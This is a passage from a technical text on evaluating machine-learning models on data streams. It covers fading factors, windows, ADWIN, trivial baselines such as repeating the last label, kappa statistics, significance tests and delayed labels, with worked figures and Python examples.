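A longer memory reduces noise but reacts more slowly. At an error rate near 50%, where noise is greatest, the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 independent cases and about 1 point with 10,000. (Gama and colleagues present these figures as full widths, but their formula gives half-widths.) At an error rate of 5%, 1,000 cases give a half-width of about 1.4 points. These figures rely on a normal approximation, so 10,000 cases seem to give the precision that required 18,444 above. The larger number comes from a bound that holds for any sample size and any loss between 0 and 1.

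For a fading factor, the corresponding quantity is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted losses that would be equally noisy. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k a^k\right)^2}{\sum_k a^{2k}} = \frac{1 - a^2}{(1-a)^2} = \frac{1+a}{1-a}$$

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) distinguish the effective sample size from the memory horizon, $1/(1-a)$, which is the total weight and about half as large. Matching the horizon to a window length therefore gives an estimate with about twice the intended effective sample size.

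| Fading factor | Memory horizon | Effective sample size | Largest 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 199 | 6.9 points |
| 0.997 | 333 | 666 | 3.8 points |
| 0.998 | 500 | 999 | 3.1 points |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 2.2 points |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 9,999 | 1.0 point |

Setting $a = (w-1)/(w+1)$ matches a window of $w$ cases. The losses then also have the same average age, $(w-1)/2$, so both estimates lag equally behind a steadily rising error rate. If the rate rises by one percentage point every 1,000 cases, a window of 1,000 lags by about half a point and a window of 10,000 by about five points, so the longer window's extra precision is worth very little.

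A quarter of a window's length after an abrupt change, new cases have 25% of the weight in the window, compared with 39% under the matched fading factor. After a full window length, the window contains no cases from the old concept, while the fading factor still gives them about 14% of the weight. A fading factor therefore gives earlier warning of the change, but a window gives an estimate less affected by the old concept once the change is well in the past.

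Memory use is rarely a reason to choose a fading factor over a window. A window stores all its losses and a fading factor needs only two numbers, but 10,000 losses take up little memory on an ordinary server. The difference matters on small embedded devices, or when one machine tracks many thousands of models.

Errors that come in streaks make all these estimates less informative. Prati and de Faria measured this effect on a fading average with a factor of 0.98, using a frozen classifier and a widely used record of Australian electricity prices. The correlations between neighbouring errors implied a variance 8.8 times as large as for independent errors, and the measured variance was 9.0 times as large. The effective sample size thus fell from 99 to about 11. On a record of airline delays, correlation multiplied the variance by only 1.04. Part of the electricity figure may be slow drift that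 their correction for trends didn't remove.

This is consistent with the martingale bound, because the expected loss given the recent past is also higher during a streak, and the average loss still follows it. But an operator usually wants to know what the loss would be on another stretch of the stream, which requires a wider interval. With a variance factor of 8.8, the half-width for 1,000 cases would grow from about 3 points to about 9.

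Rare classes limit how short the evaluation window can be. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and frauds arrive independently, a window of 1,000 payments contains no fraud about 14% of the time, which leaves recall undefined. Reducing this to 1% requires a window of about 2,300 payments, which still contains fewer than five frauds on average. Windows without the rare class are more common when its cases arrive in bursts. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, a class with a share of about 8% was absent from 58% of 60-case windows, compared with fewer than 1% if its cases had arrived independently.

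A window of a thousand payments might cover only a Monday morning, and the error would then vary with the time of day even if the model and the underlying pattern were steady. A window of one or more whole weeks avoids this, but its sample size varies with traffic.

### How memory affected drift detection

Gama and colleagues tested the effect of memory by feeding each running error into a drift detector, the Page–Hinkley test. If $x_t$ is the error estimate at time $t$ and $\bar{x}_t$ is the mean of all estimates up to then, the test computes

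$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_T$ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold $\lambda$. They set $\delta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 100. An error estimate that sits 0.3 above its running mean then adds 0.2 per case and triggers an alarm after 500 cases.

The experiment used four artificial streams, each with one abrupt drift, at case 128,000 in the LED stream and case 32,000 in the others. The learner was a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. In one version, each leaf predicts its most common class. In the other, a leaf can switch to a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as separate evidence for the class. The four streams and two tree versions gave eight settings, each with ten runs.

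With the whole-history error, the test missed the drift in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, Waveform with naive Bayes leaves, it took an average of 19,698 cases to detect the drift. With a window or fading factor, it nearly always detected the drift and raised no false alarms. The table gives the average delay, in cases, for five of the ten memories tested.

| Stream and leaf type | Fading 0.997 | Window 1,000 | Fading 0.999 | Window 2,000 | Window 5,000 |
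|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, common class | 2,155 | 2,542 | 4,279 | 3,484 | 6,419 |
| LED, naive Bayes | 486 | 725 | 872 | 1,146 | 2,162 |
| RBF, common class | 3,632 | 3,765 | 6,474 (1 run missed) | 4,631 | 9,198 (2 runs missed) |
| RBF, naive Bayes | 1,416 | 1,617 | 2,454 | 2,397 | 4,899 |
| Random tree, common class | 911 | 1,157 | 1,676 | 1,866 | 3,859 |
| Random tree, naive Bayes | 800 | 1,054 | 1,481 | 1,718 | 3,507 |
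| Waveform, common class | 1,456 | 1,637 | 2,678 | 2,491 | 5,152 |
| Waveform, naive Bayes | 836 | 1,069 | 1,420 | 1,622 | 3,133 |

Delays grew with memory in every setting. The whole-history error failed almost directly because of the choice of $\delta$. If a drift at case 32,000 raises the error rate by 30 points, the whole-history average needs another 16,000 cases to rise by 10 points, and until then the test accumulates almost nothing. For a drift at case 128,000, it would need another 64,000. A smaller $\delta$ would have helped the whole-history error, but would probably have caused more false alarms.

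In the experiments by Gama and colleagues, the length of the memory seems to have affected detection speed much more than its type (fading factor or window). The fading factor of 0.999 and the window of 2,000 have practically equal effective sample sizes, and the fading factor was faster in four settings and slower in the other four. Gama and colleagues conclude that fading factors allow faster detection than windows. The shortest fading memory did beat the shortest window in all eight settings, but that comparison is less fair because its effective sample size was 666, against 1,000 for the window.

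They also tried monitoring the ratio of a short-memory error to a long-memory one, which cut the delays to hundreds of cases. On the random-tree stream with naive Bayes leaves, the delay fell from 800 with one fading factor to 198 with two. But the ratio was less reliable, with false alarms in up to five of ten runs when the windows were 1,000 and 5,000. All the drifts in these experiments were abrupt, so the delays are weak evidence of how the estimates would handle slow drift.

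### Windows that adjust themselves

An operator who doesn't know how fast the stream will change can let the data set the window length. Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, recommend doing this with ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. ADWIN keeps adding losses to its window as long as they are consistent with a constant average. At each step it looks for a point that splits the window into an older part of $n_0$ losses and a newer part of $n_1$ whose averages differ by more than

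$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}, \qquad n = n_0 + n_1$$

If ADWIN finds a split of its window where the observed averages of the two parts differ by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$, it drops the older part. Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability of shrinking the window at a given step when nothing has changed, which is different from the $\delta$ in Page–Hinkley. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than twice $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$, ADWIN shrinks the window with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

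If the window holds 10,000 losses and $\delta$ is 0.05, the average of the newest 1,000 losses must differ from the average of the rest by about 9 percentage points before ADWIN drops anything. For the newest 100, the difference must be about 26 points. ADWIN therefore reacts quickly to large changes and slowly to small ones, which is usually what an operator wants.

The adaptive window handles slow drift less well. If the error rate rises steadily by one point per 1,000 cases, the window can grow to roughly 10,000 cases before any split passes the threshold, and by then its average is about five points below the current error rate. A fixed window of 1,000 would be half a point below. Bifet and colleagues write that the chosen length is optimal in theory, but their theorem limits false alarms and missed changes and doesn't show that the window gives the best estimate of the current error.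 The guarantees also assume that losses are independent, so streaks of errors like those in the electricity record could shrink the window when nothing lasting has changed.

Bifet and colleagues compared ADWIN with fixed windows on that same electricity record of 45,312 cases. A decision tree's accuracy fluctuated heavily with a window of 100, looked smooth with 10,000, and came closest to the ADWIN result with 1,000. On a stream of a million cases, ADWIN stayed close to a holdout estimate, while the window of 100 fluctuated and the window of 10,000 could lag. They show these results only in plots and don't measure the differences, so the evidence that ADWIN beats a sensibly chosen fixed window is fairly thin.

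### Software and settings

The loop is short enough to write by hand. This version computes all three errors for a classifier that can learn one case at a time:

```python
from collections import deque

a, w = 0.999, 2000
total = n = 0
S = N = 0.0
recent = deque(maxlen=w)

for x, y in stream:                          # in order of arrival
    loss = int(model.predict_one(x) != y)    # test
    total, n = total + loss, n + 1
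    recent.append(loss)
    S, N = loss + a * S, 1 + a * N
    model.learn_one(x, y)                    # then train

whole_history = total / n
windowed = sum(recent) / len(recent)
faded = S / N
```

The method names come from River, a Python library for learning from streams, which also provides the loop as `progressive_val_score`. MOA is a long-established Java program for the same purpose, and CapyMOA makes MOA's methods available in Python and includes a `prequential_evaluation` function. MOA's *Prequential Cross-Validation Evaluation* introduces an evaluator that uses ADWIN to set the window, and a task that runs several copies of a model side by side.

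That task follows a scheme from Bifet and colleagues, in which each arriving case tests one randomly chosen copy of the model and trains all the others. Unlike shuffled cross-validation, it never tests a copy that has already trained on later cases. Running ten copies takes roughly ten times as much computation as running one. The spread of their scores shows how sensitive the learner is to the particular cases it trained on, but not how much the error varies over time, because all the copies run on the same stream.

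Older code often uses scikit-multiflow, which its developers merged into River. The documentation for *skmultiflow.evaluation.EvaluatePrequential* lists settings that any prequential report should state: how many cases the model trains on before scoring begins, how many it receives at a time, and how many pass between reported scores. The tool returns both a mean over the whole evaluation and a current figure for the latest interval, and the two are easy to confuse when quoting results.

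Published scores show how much such details might matter. Haug and colleagues collected the accuracy that five papers reported for the same kind of decision tree on the same public data sets. On Covertype, a data set of forest types, accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%. They attribute the spread to differences in evaluation strategy and unspecified behaviour, but they didn't rerun the experiments to identify the settings responsible.

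## Checking a prequential score against trivial baselines and chance

A prequential score can accurately record past performance and still overstate what a model has learnt. In many streams the same label comes up many times in a row, so a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label makes few mistakes. A lead over another model may also be due to chance, because two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds rarely get the same score.

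### Repeating the last label

The Electricity data, the Australian price record from the experiments above, consists of half-hourly cases from 1996 to 1998. The label is UP or DOWN, depending on how the price compares with its average over the previous 24 hours. DOWN accounts for 58% of cases. After a DOWN, the next label is DOWN 87% of the time, and after an UP it is UP 83% of the time. The share of cases in which repeating the last label is correct is therefore

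$$0.58 \times 0.87 + 0.42 \times 0.83 \approx 0.85$$

If successive labels were independent, it would be only $0.58^2 + 0.42^2$, or about 51%.

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, reported an accuracy of 85.3% for the rule and ran learning algorithms on the same data. Naive Bayes reached 74.2%, and a single classifier that restarts whenever the drift detector DDM raises an alarm reached 82.7%. The published figure for DWM, an adaptive ensemble of naive Bayes models, was 80.8%. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, collected 16 published accuracies, of which only six beat the rule. The highest, 89.6%, came from a test on part of the data.

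The next table compares the rule with always predicting the most common class. The Airlines figures come from the 2013 survey, and the rest come from *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014).

| Data | Most common class | Repeat the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 58% | 85% |
| Forest Covertype (seven forest types) | 49% | 95% |
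| KDD99 (network intrusions) | 56% | 99% |
| Airlines (flight delays) | 55% | 58% |
| Ozone (high-ozone days) | 97% | 95% |

Forest Covertype is an odd choice for a stream because its cases have no time stamps. The 581,012 cases are 30-metre squares of forest in Colorado, listed in geographical order. Neighbouring squares usually have the same kind of trees, which explains the 95%. Bifet, Read and colleagues tested naive Bayes, two streaming decision trees and an ensemble of trees, and all four did worse than the rule. The published decision-tree accuracies that Haug and colleagues collected are also far below the rule's, assuming those papers kept the original order.

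The rule needs each label before the next prediction. If the live system will also get labels that quickly, the model should use them too. Žliobaitė and colleagues propose multiplying the model's probability for each class by a correction for the last label:

$$P(y_t = i \mid x_t, y_{t-1}) \;\propto\; P(y_t = i \mid x_t)\,\frac{P(y_t = i \mid y_{t-1})}{P(y_t = i)}$$

Suppose a model of the Electricity data gives UP a probability of 40%, and the last label was UP. The correction multiplies the probability of UP by $0.83/0.42 \approx 1.98$ and that of DOWN by $0.17/0.58 \approx 0.29$. After rescaling, the probability of UP is about 82%. The formula assumes that the last label affects the current inputs only through the current label. A simpler option is to add the last label to the inputs. In tests by Bifet, Read and colleagues, this generally made two streaming decision trees score higher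 than the rule of repeating the last label on both Electricity and Covertype.

### Random drift alarms can raise accuracy

Runs of equal labels also distort comparisons of drift detectors. Žliobaitė showed this with a detector that raises alarms at random, with a fixed probability after each case. The classifier ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, it always predicts DOWN and gets 58% of the Electricity cases right. More frequent alarms raise its accuracy, up to 85% with an alarm after every case, because the classifier then repeats the last label.

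If the labels were independent, accuracy would be 51% with an alarm after every case but 58% with no alarms, not 51% at any alarm rate as Žliobaitė states. Random alarms therefore help only because the labels come in runs.

A detector that raises many false alarms can therefore look better than one that correctly raises none. To check for this, an operator can restart the same learner at random times, as often on average as the detector does. If accuracy is just as high, the timing of the detector's alarms did not improve it. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) compared detectors with several other ways of adapting and found that traditional batch learning often performed better than drift-aware methods.

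It is better to judge a drift detector by when it raises its alarms, but this requires known drift dates, which real data rarely have. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) built 11 data sets from an optical sensor that records flying insects. They controlled the changes, so they know when each happens and what pattern it follows.

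### The kappa-temporal statistic

Kappa statistics rescale accuracy so that a chosen baseline scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Kappa-temporal uses the repeat-last-label rule as its baseline. If the model's accuracy is $p$ and the rule's accuracy on the same cases is $p_{\text{per}}$, then

$$\kappa_{\text{per}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{per}}}{1 - p_{\text{per}}}$$

A positive value is the share of the rule's errors that the model eliminates. A negative value means the model makes more errors than the rule. On the Electricity data, where the rule is wrong 14.7% of the time, the accuracies in Žliobaitė's note give the following values.

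| Model | Accuracy | Kappa-temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Always DOWN | 57.5% | −1.89 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.2% | −0.76 |
| Naive Bayes ensemble (DWM) | 80.8% | −0.31 |
| Single classifier with DDM | 82.7% | −0.18 |
| Repeat the last label | 85.3% | 0 |
| Leveraging Bagging (an ensemble of trees) | 88.6% | 0.22 |

The older Cohen's kappa has the same form, but its baseline guesses at random, predicting each class as often as the model does. The repeat-last-label rule predicts DOWN 58% of the time, so its random baseline is right 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa for the rule is therefore $(0.853 - 0.513)/(1 - 0.513) \approx 0.70$, which would look like a good score even though the rule has learnt nothing from the inputs.

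Cohen's kappa can be positive even for a model that does worse than always predicting the most common class. In an example from Bifet and colleagues' 2015 paper, one class makes up 70% of cases and the model is right 65% of the time. The model's predictions are more evenly split than the labels, so random guessing in the same proportions as those predictions would be right 48% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is 0.33. Using the accuracy of always predicting the most common class as the baseline instead, the same formula gives $(0.65 - 0.70)/(1 - 0.70) \approx -0.17$.

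Conversely, kappa-temporal can be well above zero for a model that never predicts a rare class. On the Ozone data, a model that always predicts an ordinary day is right 97% of the time, while repeating the last label is right 95% of the time, so the model gets a kappa-temporal of roughly 0.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both Cohen's kappa and kappa-temporal. They also define a combined measure, the geometric mean of the two, with negative values set to zero. The Ozone model's Cohen's kappa is 0, so its combined score is also 0.

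Kappa-temporal becomes very sensitive when the rule is nearly perfect. On KDD99, where the rule is right 99% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in the model's accuracy lowers kappa-temporal by a full unit. It can vary widely over short windows, so it helps to report the model's and the rule's accuracies alongside it.

MOA, the stream software described earlier, includes both the rule and the statistic. Its *temporal dependency in classification* lists them as "NoChange" and "Kappa+ or Kappa Temp". The symbol "κ+" means kappa-temporal in the 2013 paper but the combined measure in the 2014 paper.

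### A classifier that never sees the images

The same problem arises with image streams. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined two benchmarks that present photographs in chronological order. CGLM has about 460,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks from Wikimedia Commons. CLOC has 39 million Flickr pictures, and models must identify which of 713 places each one shows. Researchers usually score models on these streams by online accuracy, the share of correct predictions on the images that arrive next.

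Hammoud and colleagues tested a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few. It reached 50% accuracy on CGLM using only the last label, and 17% on CLOC using the last ten. Random guessing would get 0.01% on CGLM and 2% on CLOC. People probably upload several pictures of the same place in a row, which would explain why the blind classifier beats chance.

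A real network can exploit these runs too. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, always on the newest images. It reached 82% online accuracy on CGLM and 27% on CLOC. When they tested the final model on unseen images from the whole period, its accuracy was only 5% on CGLM and 1% on CLOC.

Their remedy is to score each model on images that arrive later in the stream. They chose the shortest distance ahead at which the blind classifier did no better than guessing, which was 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. With this measure, networks trained on the newest images lost much of their accuracy. Networks trained on a random sample of all past images kept nearly all of theirs and scored much higher.

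The drawback is a longer horizon. The model has not trained on the images in between, although a live system with immediate labels would have. More real drift can also occur before the test image arrives, so Hammoud and colleagues keep the distance as short as possible.

Hammoud and colleagues call the runs "spurious" correlations, but whether they are spurious depends on the deployment. If the previous photograph's label will be available when the next one arrives, the run is useful information and online accuracy is an appropriate measure. A system whose labels arrive much later can't use the run and needs to be tested with that delay.

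### What a 2026 benchmark reports

Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams*, tested large networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. During the stream, these models make each prediction from a set of recent labelled rows. They adapt without further training, as newer rows replace older ones.

Their nine streams still include Electricity but not Forest Covertype, which would fail their requirement that rows be in order of arrival. They report the accuracy of both trivial rules, along with Cohen's kappa and kappa-temporal. This benchmark avoids the main faults of the older ones, but a single benchmark doesn't show that this has become standard practice.

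On the Electricity dataset, an adaptive decision tree had an accuracy of 83.9%, below the 85.3% of the rule that repeats the last label. The best conventional ensemble reached 90.0%, and the strongest foundation model, TabFM, reached 95.0% using the latest 1,000 labelled rows. Their kappa-temporal scores are about 0.32 and 0.66, so TabFM eliminated about twice as large a share of the rule's errors as the ensemble did. TabFM may still rely partly on runs of equal labels, because its stored rows include the most recent labels. Comparing it with a simple learner that has the last label as an input would help show how much it gains from the other inputs.

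In two of the other streams, by contrast, labels hardly ever repeat from one row to the next. Predicting the last label was right 0.0% of the time on the "rialto" stream, where the task is to recognise ten buildings by the Rialto bridge in Venice, and 1.1% of the time on a stream of household electricity meters. With ten classes of similar size, independent labels would repeat about 10% of the time, so this lack of repetition is also a form of dependence. If the rows go through the buildings in a fixed order, for example, a rule based on that order would be right almost every time, but kappa-temporal would not reveal this. A better baseline here predicts whichever label has most often followed the last one. Another option is to repeat the label from several rows back.

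### When identical algorithms seem to differ

Once a model beats the trivial rules, the next comparison is usually with another model. A common choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one of the two models is wrong. If the first model alone is wrong $a$ times and the second alone $b$ times, the test calculates

$$M = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

and declares a difference at the 5% level if $M$ exceeds 3.84. Suppose that two models disagree in this way on 10% of cases, and the errors split 50.5 to 49.5. After 10,000 cases, the counts are 505 and 495, and $M$ is 0.1. After a million cases, they are 50,500 and 49,500, and $M$ is 10. The accuracies differ by 0.1 percentage points both times, but only the longer stream gives a significant result.

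Bifet and colleagues measured how often this happens by training pairs of random forests that differed only in their random seeds, on artificial streams and on three real data sets, including Electricity. To see whether the tests could also detect real differences, they compared models after randomly altering 5% of one model's predictions. They ran ten copies, or folds, of each model and tried three ways of dividing the cases among the copies.

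McNemar's test needs only one copy of each model. The sign test counts the folds in which each model does better, and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result at a nominal 5% level in the prequential versions of the experiment.

| Test and division of cases | Same algorithm, different seeds | 5% of predictions altered |
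|---|---|---|
| McNemar, bootstrap | 77% | 88% |
| McNemar, cross-validation | 80% | 94% |
| McNemar, split | 42% | 56% |
| Sign test, bootstrap | 12% | 77% |
| Sign test, cross-validation | 12% | 83% |
| Sign test, split | 9% | 44% |
| Wilcoxon, bootstrap | 11% | 80% |
| Wilcoxon, cross-validation | 10% | 84% |
| Wilcoxon, split | 19% | 54% |

Bifet and colleagues conclude that McNemar's test is misleading on streams and recommend Wilcoxon's test. I think this is right for comparing algorithms. However, two forests trained with different seeds are different models, and their error rates on a given stream may really differ slightly. An operator choosing between two trained models wants to know about such differences, although a difference of 0.1 points rarely matters. McNemar's test also assumes that cases are independent, so streaks of errors can produce false alarms even when the two models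 are equally good.

The sign test's threshold partly explains its rate of 9% to 12%. In the worked example from Bifet and colleagues, a model needs to win at least eight of the ten folds. If the folds are independent and the models equally good, a given model does this with probability $56/1024$, or 5.5%, and the chance that either model does is 10.9%. A threshold of nine wins would reduce the latter to 2.1%. The Wilcoxon test's threshold in the same example corresponds to about 5% for both directions together, so its excess is more likely to come from dependence between the folds, which Bifet and colleagues suggest as the reason for both tests' excess.

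### What the folds can replace

All three schemes produce several scores from one pass through the stream. The cross-validation scheme is the one described earlier. The split scheme reverses it, and each case trains one copy of the model and tests the other nine. In the bootstrap scheme, each copy gives each case a random training weight that averages 1. When the weight is zero, which happens about 37% of the time, the copy uses the case only for testing. In the prequential versions of these schemes, each copy also predicts its training cases before learning from them.

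Bifet and colleagues prefer the bootstrap version because it detected real differences nearly as well as cross-validation in about two thirds of the time, averaging 813 seconds against 1,202. The split version took only 109 seconds, but each copy of the model learns from a tenth of the data. After a drift, each copy therefore needs about ten times as long to collect the same number of new cases, so its error can differ considerably from that of the model in use.

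The folds are a reasonable substitute for rerunning an algorithm on slightly different training data. They are most useful for an algorithm with no random element, which would get the same score every time it ran on a single stream. But the folds are far from independent. In the cross-validation version, any two copies share about eight ninths of their training cases.

Since all the copies run on one stream, the folds can't replace separate time periods or separate streams. If an algorithm happens to suit the one abrupt change in a stream, it may win all ten folds and still lose at the next change. Evidence that an algorithm is better in general has to come from many different streams. In the benchmark by Verma and colleagues, TabFM beat 12 of 13 competitors on all nine streams. The smallest two-sided p-value that Wilcoxon's test can give with nine streams is $2/2^9$, or 0.0039. Correcting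 for 13 comparisons lowers the first threshold to $0.05/13$, or 0.0038, so even winning on all nine streams falls just short of significance.

### Confidence sequences for the difference between two models

To compare two particular models on one stream, an operator can use the confidence sequences mentioned earlier, which Choe and Ramdas developed for this purpose. Let $\hat\delta_i$ be the difference between the two models' scores on case $i$, and $\hat\Delta_t$ its average over the first $t$ cases. The quantity they estimate is

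$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}_{i-1}\big[\hat\delta_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{i-1}$ is the expectation given everything that happened before the outcome of case $i$. It is the average expected advantage of one model over the other so far, and it can change as the stream drifts.

If every difference lies between $-c/2$ and $c/2$, the interval at time $t$ is

$$\hat\Delta_t \pm \frac{u(\hat V_t)}{t}, \qquad \hat V_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\hat\delta_i - \hat\Delta_{i-1}\big)^2$$

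where $u$ is a boundary function that depends on $c$ and the chosen confidence level. The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95%, the intervals contain $\Delta_t$ at every $t$ simultaneously, even if the stream drifts or its cases are dependent. The older Diebold–Mariano test, by contrast, assumes stationarity and a sample size chosen in advance.

The interval is narrower when the models usually make the same mistakes, because $\hat V_t$ is then small. With 0–1 loss and 10,000 cases, a simpler interval that ignores the observed variance has a half-width of about three percentage points. If the models differ in correctness on only 5% of cases, a rough calculation puts the half-width of the variance-based interval below one point.

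Choe and Ramdas used the method to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities from Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the interval showed that the betting odds had been better on average.

They also warn against the stronger-sounding alternative of testing whether one forecaster is never better than the other. Suppose one forecaster is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, and a careless reader may take that as evidence in its favour. The average difference correctly shows that it is worse overall.

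The repeat-last-label rule can be one of the two models compared. On the 45,312 Electricity cases, the simpler version of the interval has a half-width of about 1.4 points if the operator tunes it for that length. Leveraging Bagging led the rule by 3.3 points, which gives an interval from about 1.9 to 4.7 points, so Leveraging Bagging was better on average. A classifier with another drift detector, EDDM, scored 84.9% in Žliobaitė's tests, 0.4 points below the rule. The interval for that difference includes zero, so it doesn't show which of the two was better. Both conclusions concern the average over 1996 to 1998, and the model that was better over that period may not be better in the next.

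## Evaluating when labels arrive late or only for some cases

The prequential loop described so far gives the model each label before the next case arrives. Many real systems wait much longer for labels. A bank may learn of a fraud weeks after the payment, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. If the loop ignores the delay, its performance estimate is too optimistic because the simulated model learns from labels that the real one doesn't have yet. Missing labels are a separate problem because the labeled cases may differ from the rest.

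In the random-walk example, a model that updates once per period has an expected squared error of 1.25 when labels arrive immediately. If every label arrives four periods later, the newest known level is five steps old instead of one. Each step adds 0.25, so the expected error rises to $1 + 5 \times 0.25 = 2.25$. An evaluation loop that supplies labels instantly gives 1.25 even for a system whose labels arrive late in deployment.

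### A loop with two clocks

The corrected loop keeps a queue of cases that are waiting for their labels:

1. Put all arrivals of inputs and all arrivals of labels into one list, in order of time.
2. When a case's inputs arrive, predict its label with the current model and store the inputs, the prediction and the time in the queue.
3. When a label arrives, find its case in the queue and score the stored prediction.
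4. Train the model on that case and remove it from the queue.
5. At the end of the record, report how many cases are still waiting.

```python
pending, losses = {}, []
for time, kind, case, value in events:        # in order of time
    if kind == "inputs":
        pending[case] = (time, value, model.predict_one(value))
    else:                                     # a label has arrived
        made, x, guess = pending.pop(case)
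        losses.append((made, time, int(guess != value)))
        model.learn_one(x, value)
```

In step 3, the operator must not use the current model to make a new prediction, because that model has learnt from labels that arrived in the meantime. River's `progressive_val_score` runs the same kind of loop if the user sets its `delay` argument.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, describe such a system as having two clocks. With a label delay of $\tau$, calculations that need labels, such as a running accuracy, can use cases only up to time $t - \tau$. Checks that need only inputs, such as one for a broken data feed, can run at the current time $t$. Their software automatically tests that no label-based calculation reads a case newer than $t - \tau$. An operator can check any loop similarly by scrambling all labels that had not arrived by some date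 and rerunning it. The predictions made up to that date should stay the same.

The next table shows eight cases with a label delay of three cases. The label of case 1 arrives after the prediction for case 4, and so on. The model predicts the last label it has received, and all labels before case 1 were A.

| Case | True label | Prediction, instant labels | Prediction, delay of three | Label that then arrives | Still waiting | Running error with the delay |
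|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | none | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | A | A | A | none | 1–2 | none yet |
| 3 | A | A | A | none | 1–3 | none yet |
| 4 | B | A (wrong) | A (wrong) | case 1 | 2–4 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | B | B | A (wrong) | case 2 | 3–5 | 0 of 2 |
| 6 | B | B | A (wrong) | case 3 | 4–6 | 0 of 3 |
| 7 | B | B | A (wrong) | case 4 | 5–7 | 1 of 4 |
| 8 | B | B | B | case 5 | 6–8 | 2 of 5 |

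The model makes one mistake with instant labels and four with delayed labels. The delay also postpones scoring, so the running error is still zero after case 6, although the model has just made three mistakes in a row.

This is why the code stores both the prediction date and the date the label arrived with each loss. Grouping losses by prediction date shows when the model did badly. The operator needs the arrival date to reconstruct which losses were available to a drift alarm on a given day.

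In the fraud system described earlier, investigators label the riskiest payments at once, while labels for the others take weeks to arrive. If the operator replays the record with a new model, the quick labels still belong to payments that the old model flagged, although the new model would have flagged different ones. Banks also take time to check and approve a retrained model. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* points out that evaluations of retraining methods in finance ignore this delay. To include it, the operator can train a copy of the model in step 4 and use that copy for predictions only from its release date.

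*Label delay in online continual learning* compared training on late labels as they arrive with existing methods that also learn from the unlabelled cases. In tests on several image streams, including CGLM and CLOC, none of those methods did better.

### Scoring predictions that change while a case waits

Some systems can revise a prediction before the label arrives. An airport display may show a flight as on time at departure and as delayed an hour later, because other flights have since landed late. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020), in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, score these revisions with a method they call continuous re-evaluation. Each time a set number of new labels arrives, the current model predicts again for every case still waiting for its label. Once a case's label is known, the method divides the case's waiting time into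 100 equal parts and scores the prediction that stood for most of each part.

The parts are shares of the waiting time rather than fixed numbers of hours, because labels take longer to arrive in some cases than in others. Five hours after departure, only the longest or latest flights still lack labels, so comparing accuracy from hour to hour would mean comparing different sets of flights.

The table shows some of the results. In the Electricity task, models predict price movements at least 24 hours ahead. In Covertype, labels arrive after an artificial delay of 1,000 cases. In Airlines, models predict whether flights to Atlanta will arrive early, on time or late.

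| Data and method | First prediction | Halfway | Just before the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, repeat the last label | 49.8% | 48.3% | 85.4% |
| Electricity, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 63.8% | 71.6% |
| Covertype, naive Bayes | 61.1% | 64.1% | 70.9% |
| Covertype, adaptive random forest | 51.1% | 57.2% | 80.9% |
| Airlines, most common class | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.6% |
| Airlines, nearest neighbours | 44.7% | 47.1% | 50.3% |

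In the Electricity and Covertype streams, labels arrive in the same order as the cases. Just before a case's label arrives, the model has trained on all the earlier cases and none of the later ones, as in a loop with instant labels. The last column therefore shows the results that loop would give. Repeating the last label would rank best for Electricity, though it is right only half the time when the prediction is due. For Covertype, the loop would favour the adaptive forest, which is ten points behind naive Bayes at the first prediction. On Airlines, none of the learning methods beat always predicting the most common class at departure.

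Grzenda and colleagues also combine the scores into a single figure. If $\Lambda_b$ is the accuracy in part $b$ of the waiting time, with $b = 0$ for the first prediction and $B = 100$ parts, then

$$\Psi_\alpha = \frac{\sum_{b=0}^{B} \Lambda_b\, \alpha^{-b/B}}{\sum_{b=0}^{B} \alpha^{-b/B}}$$

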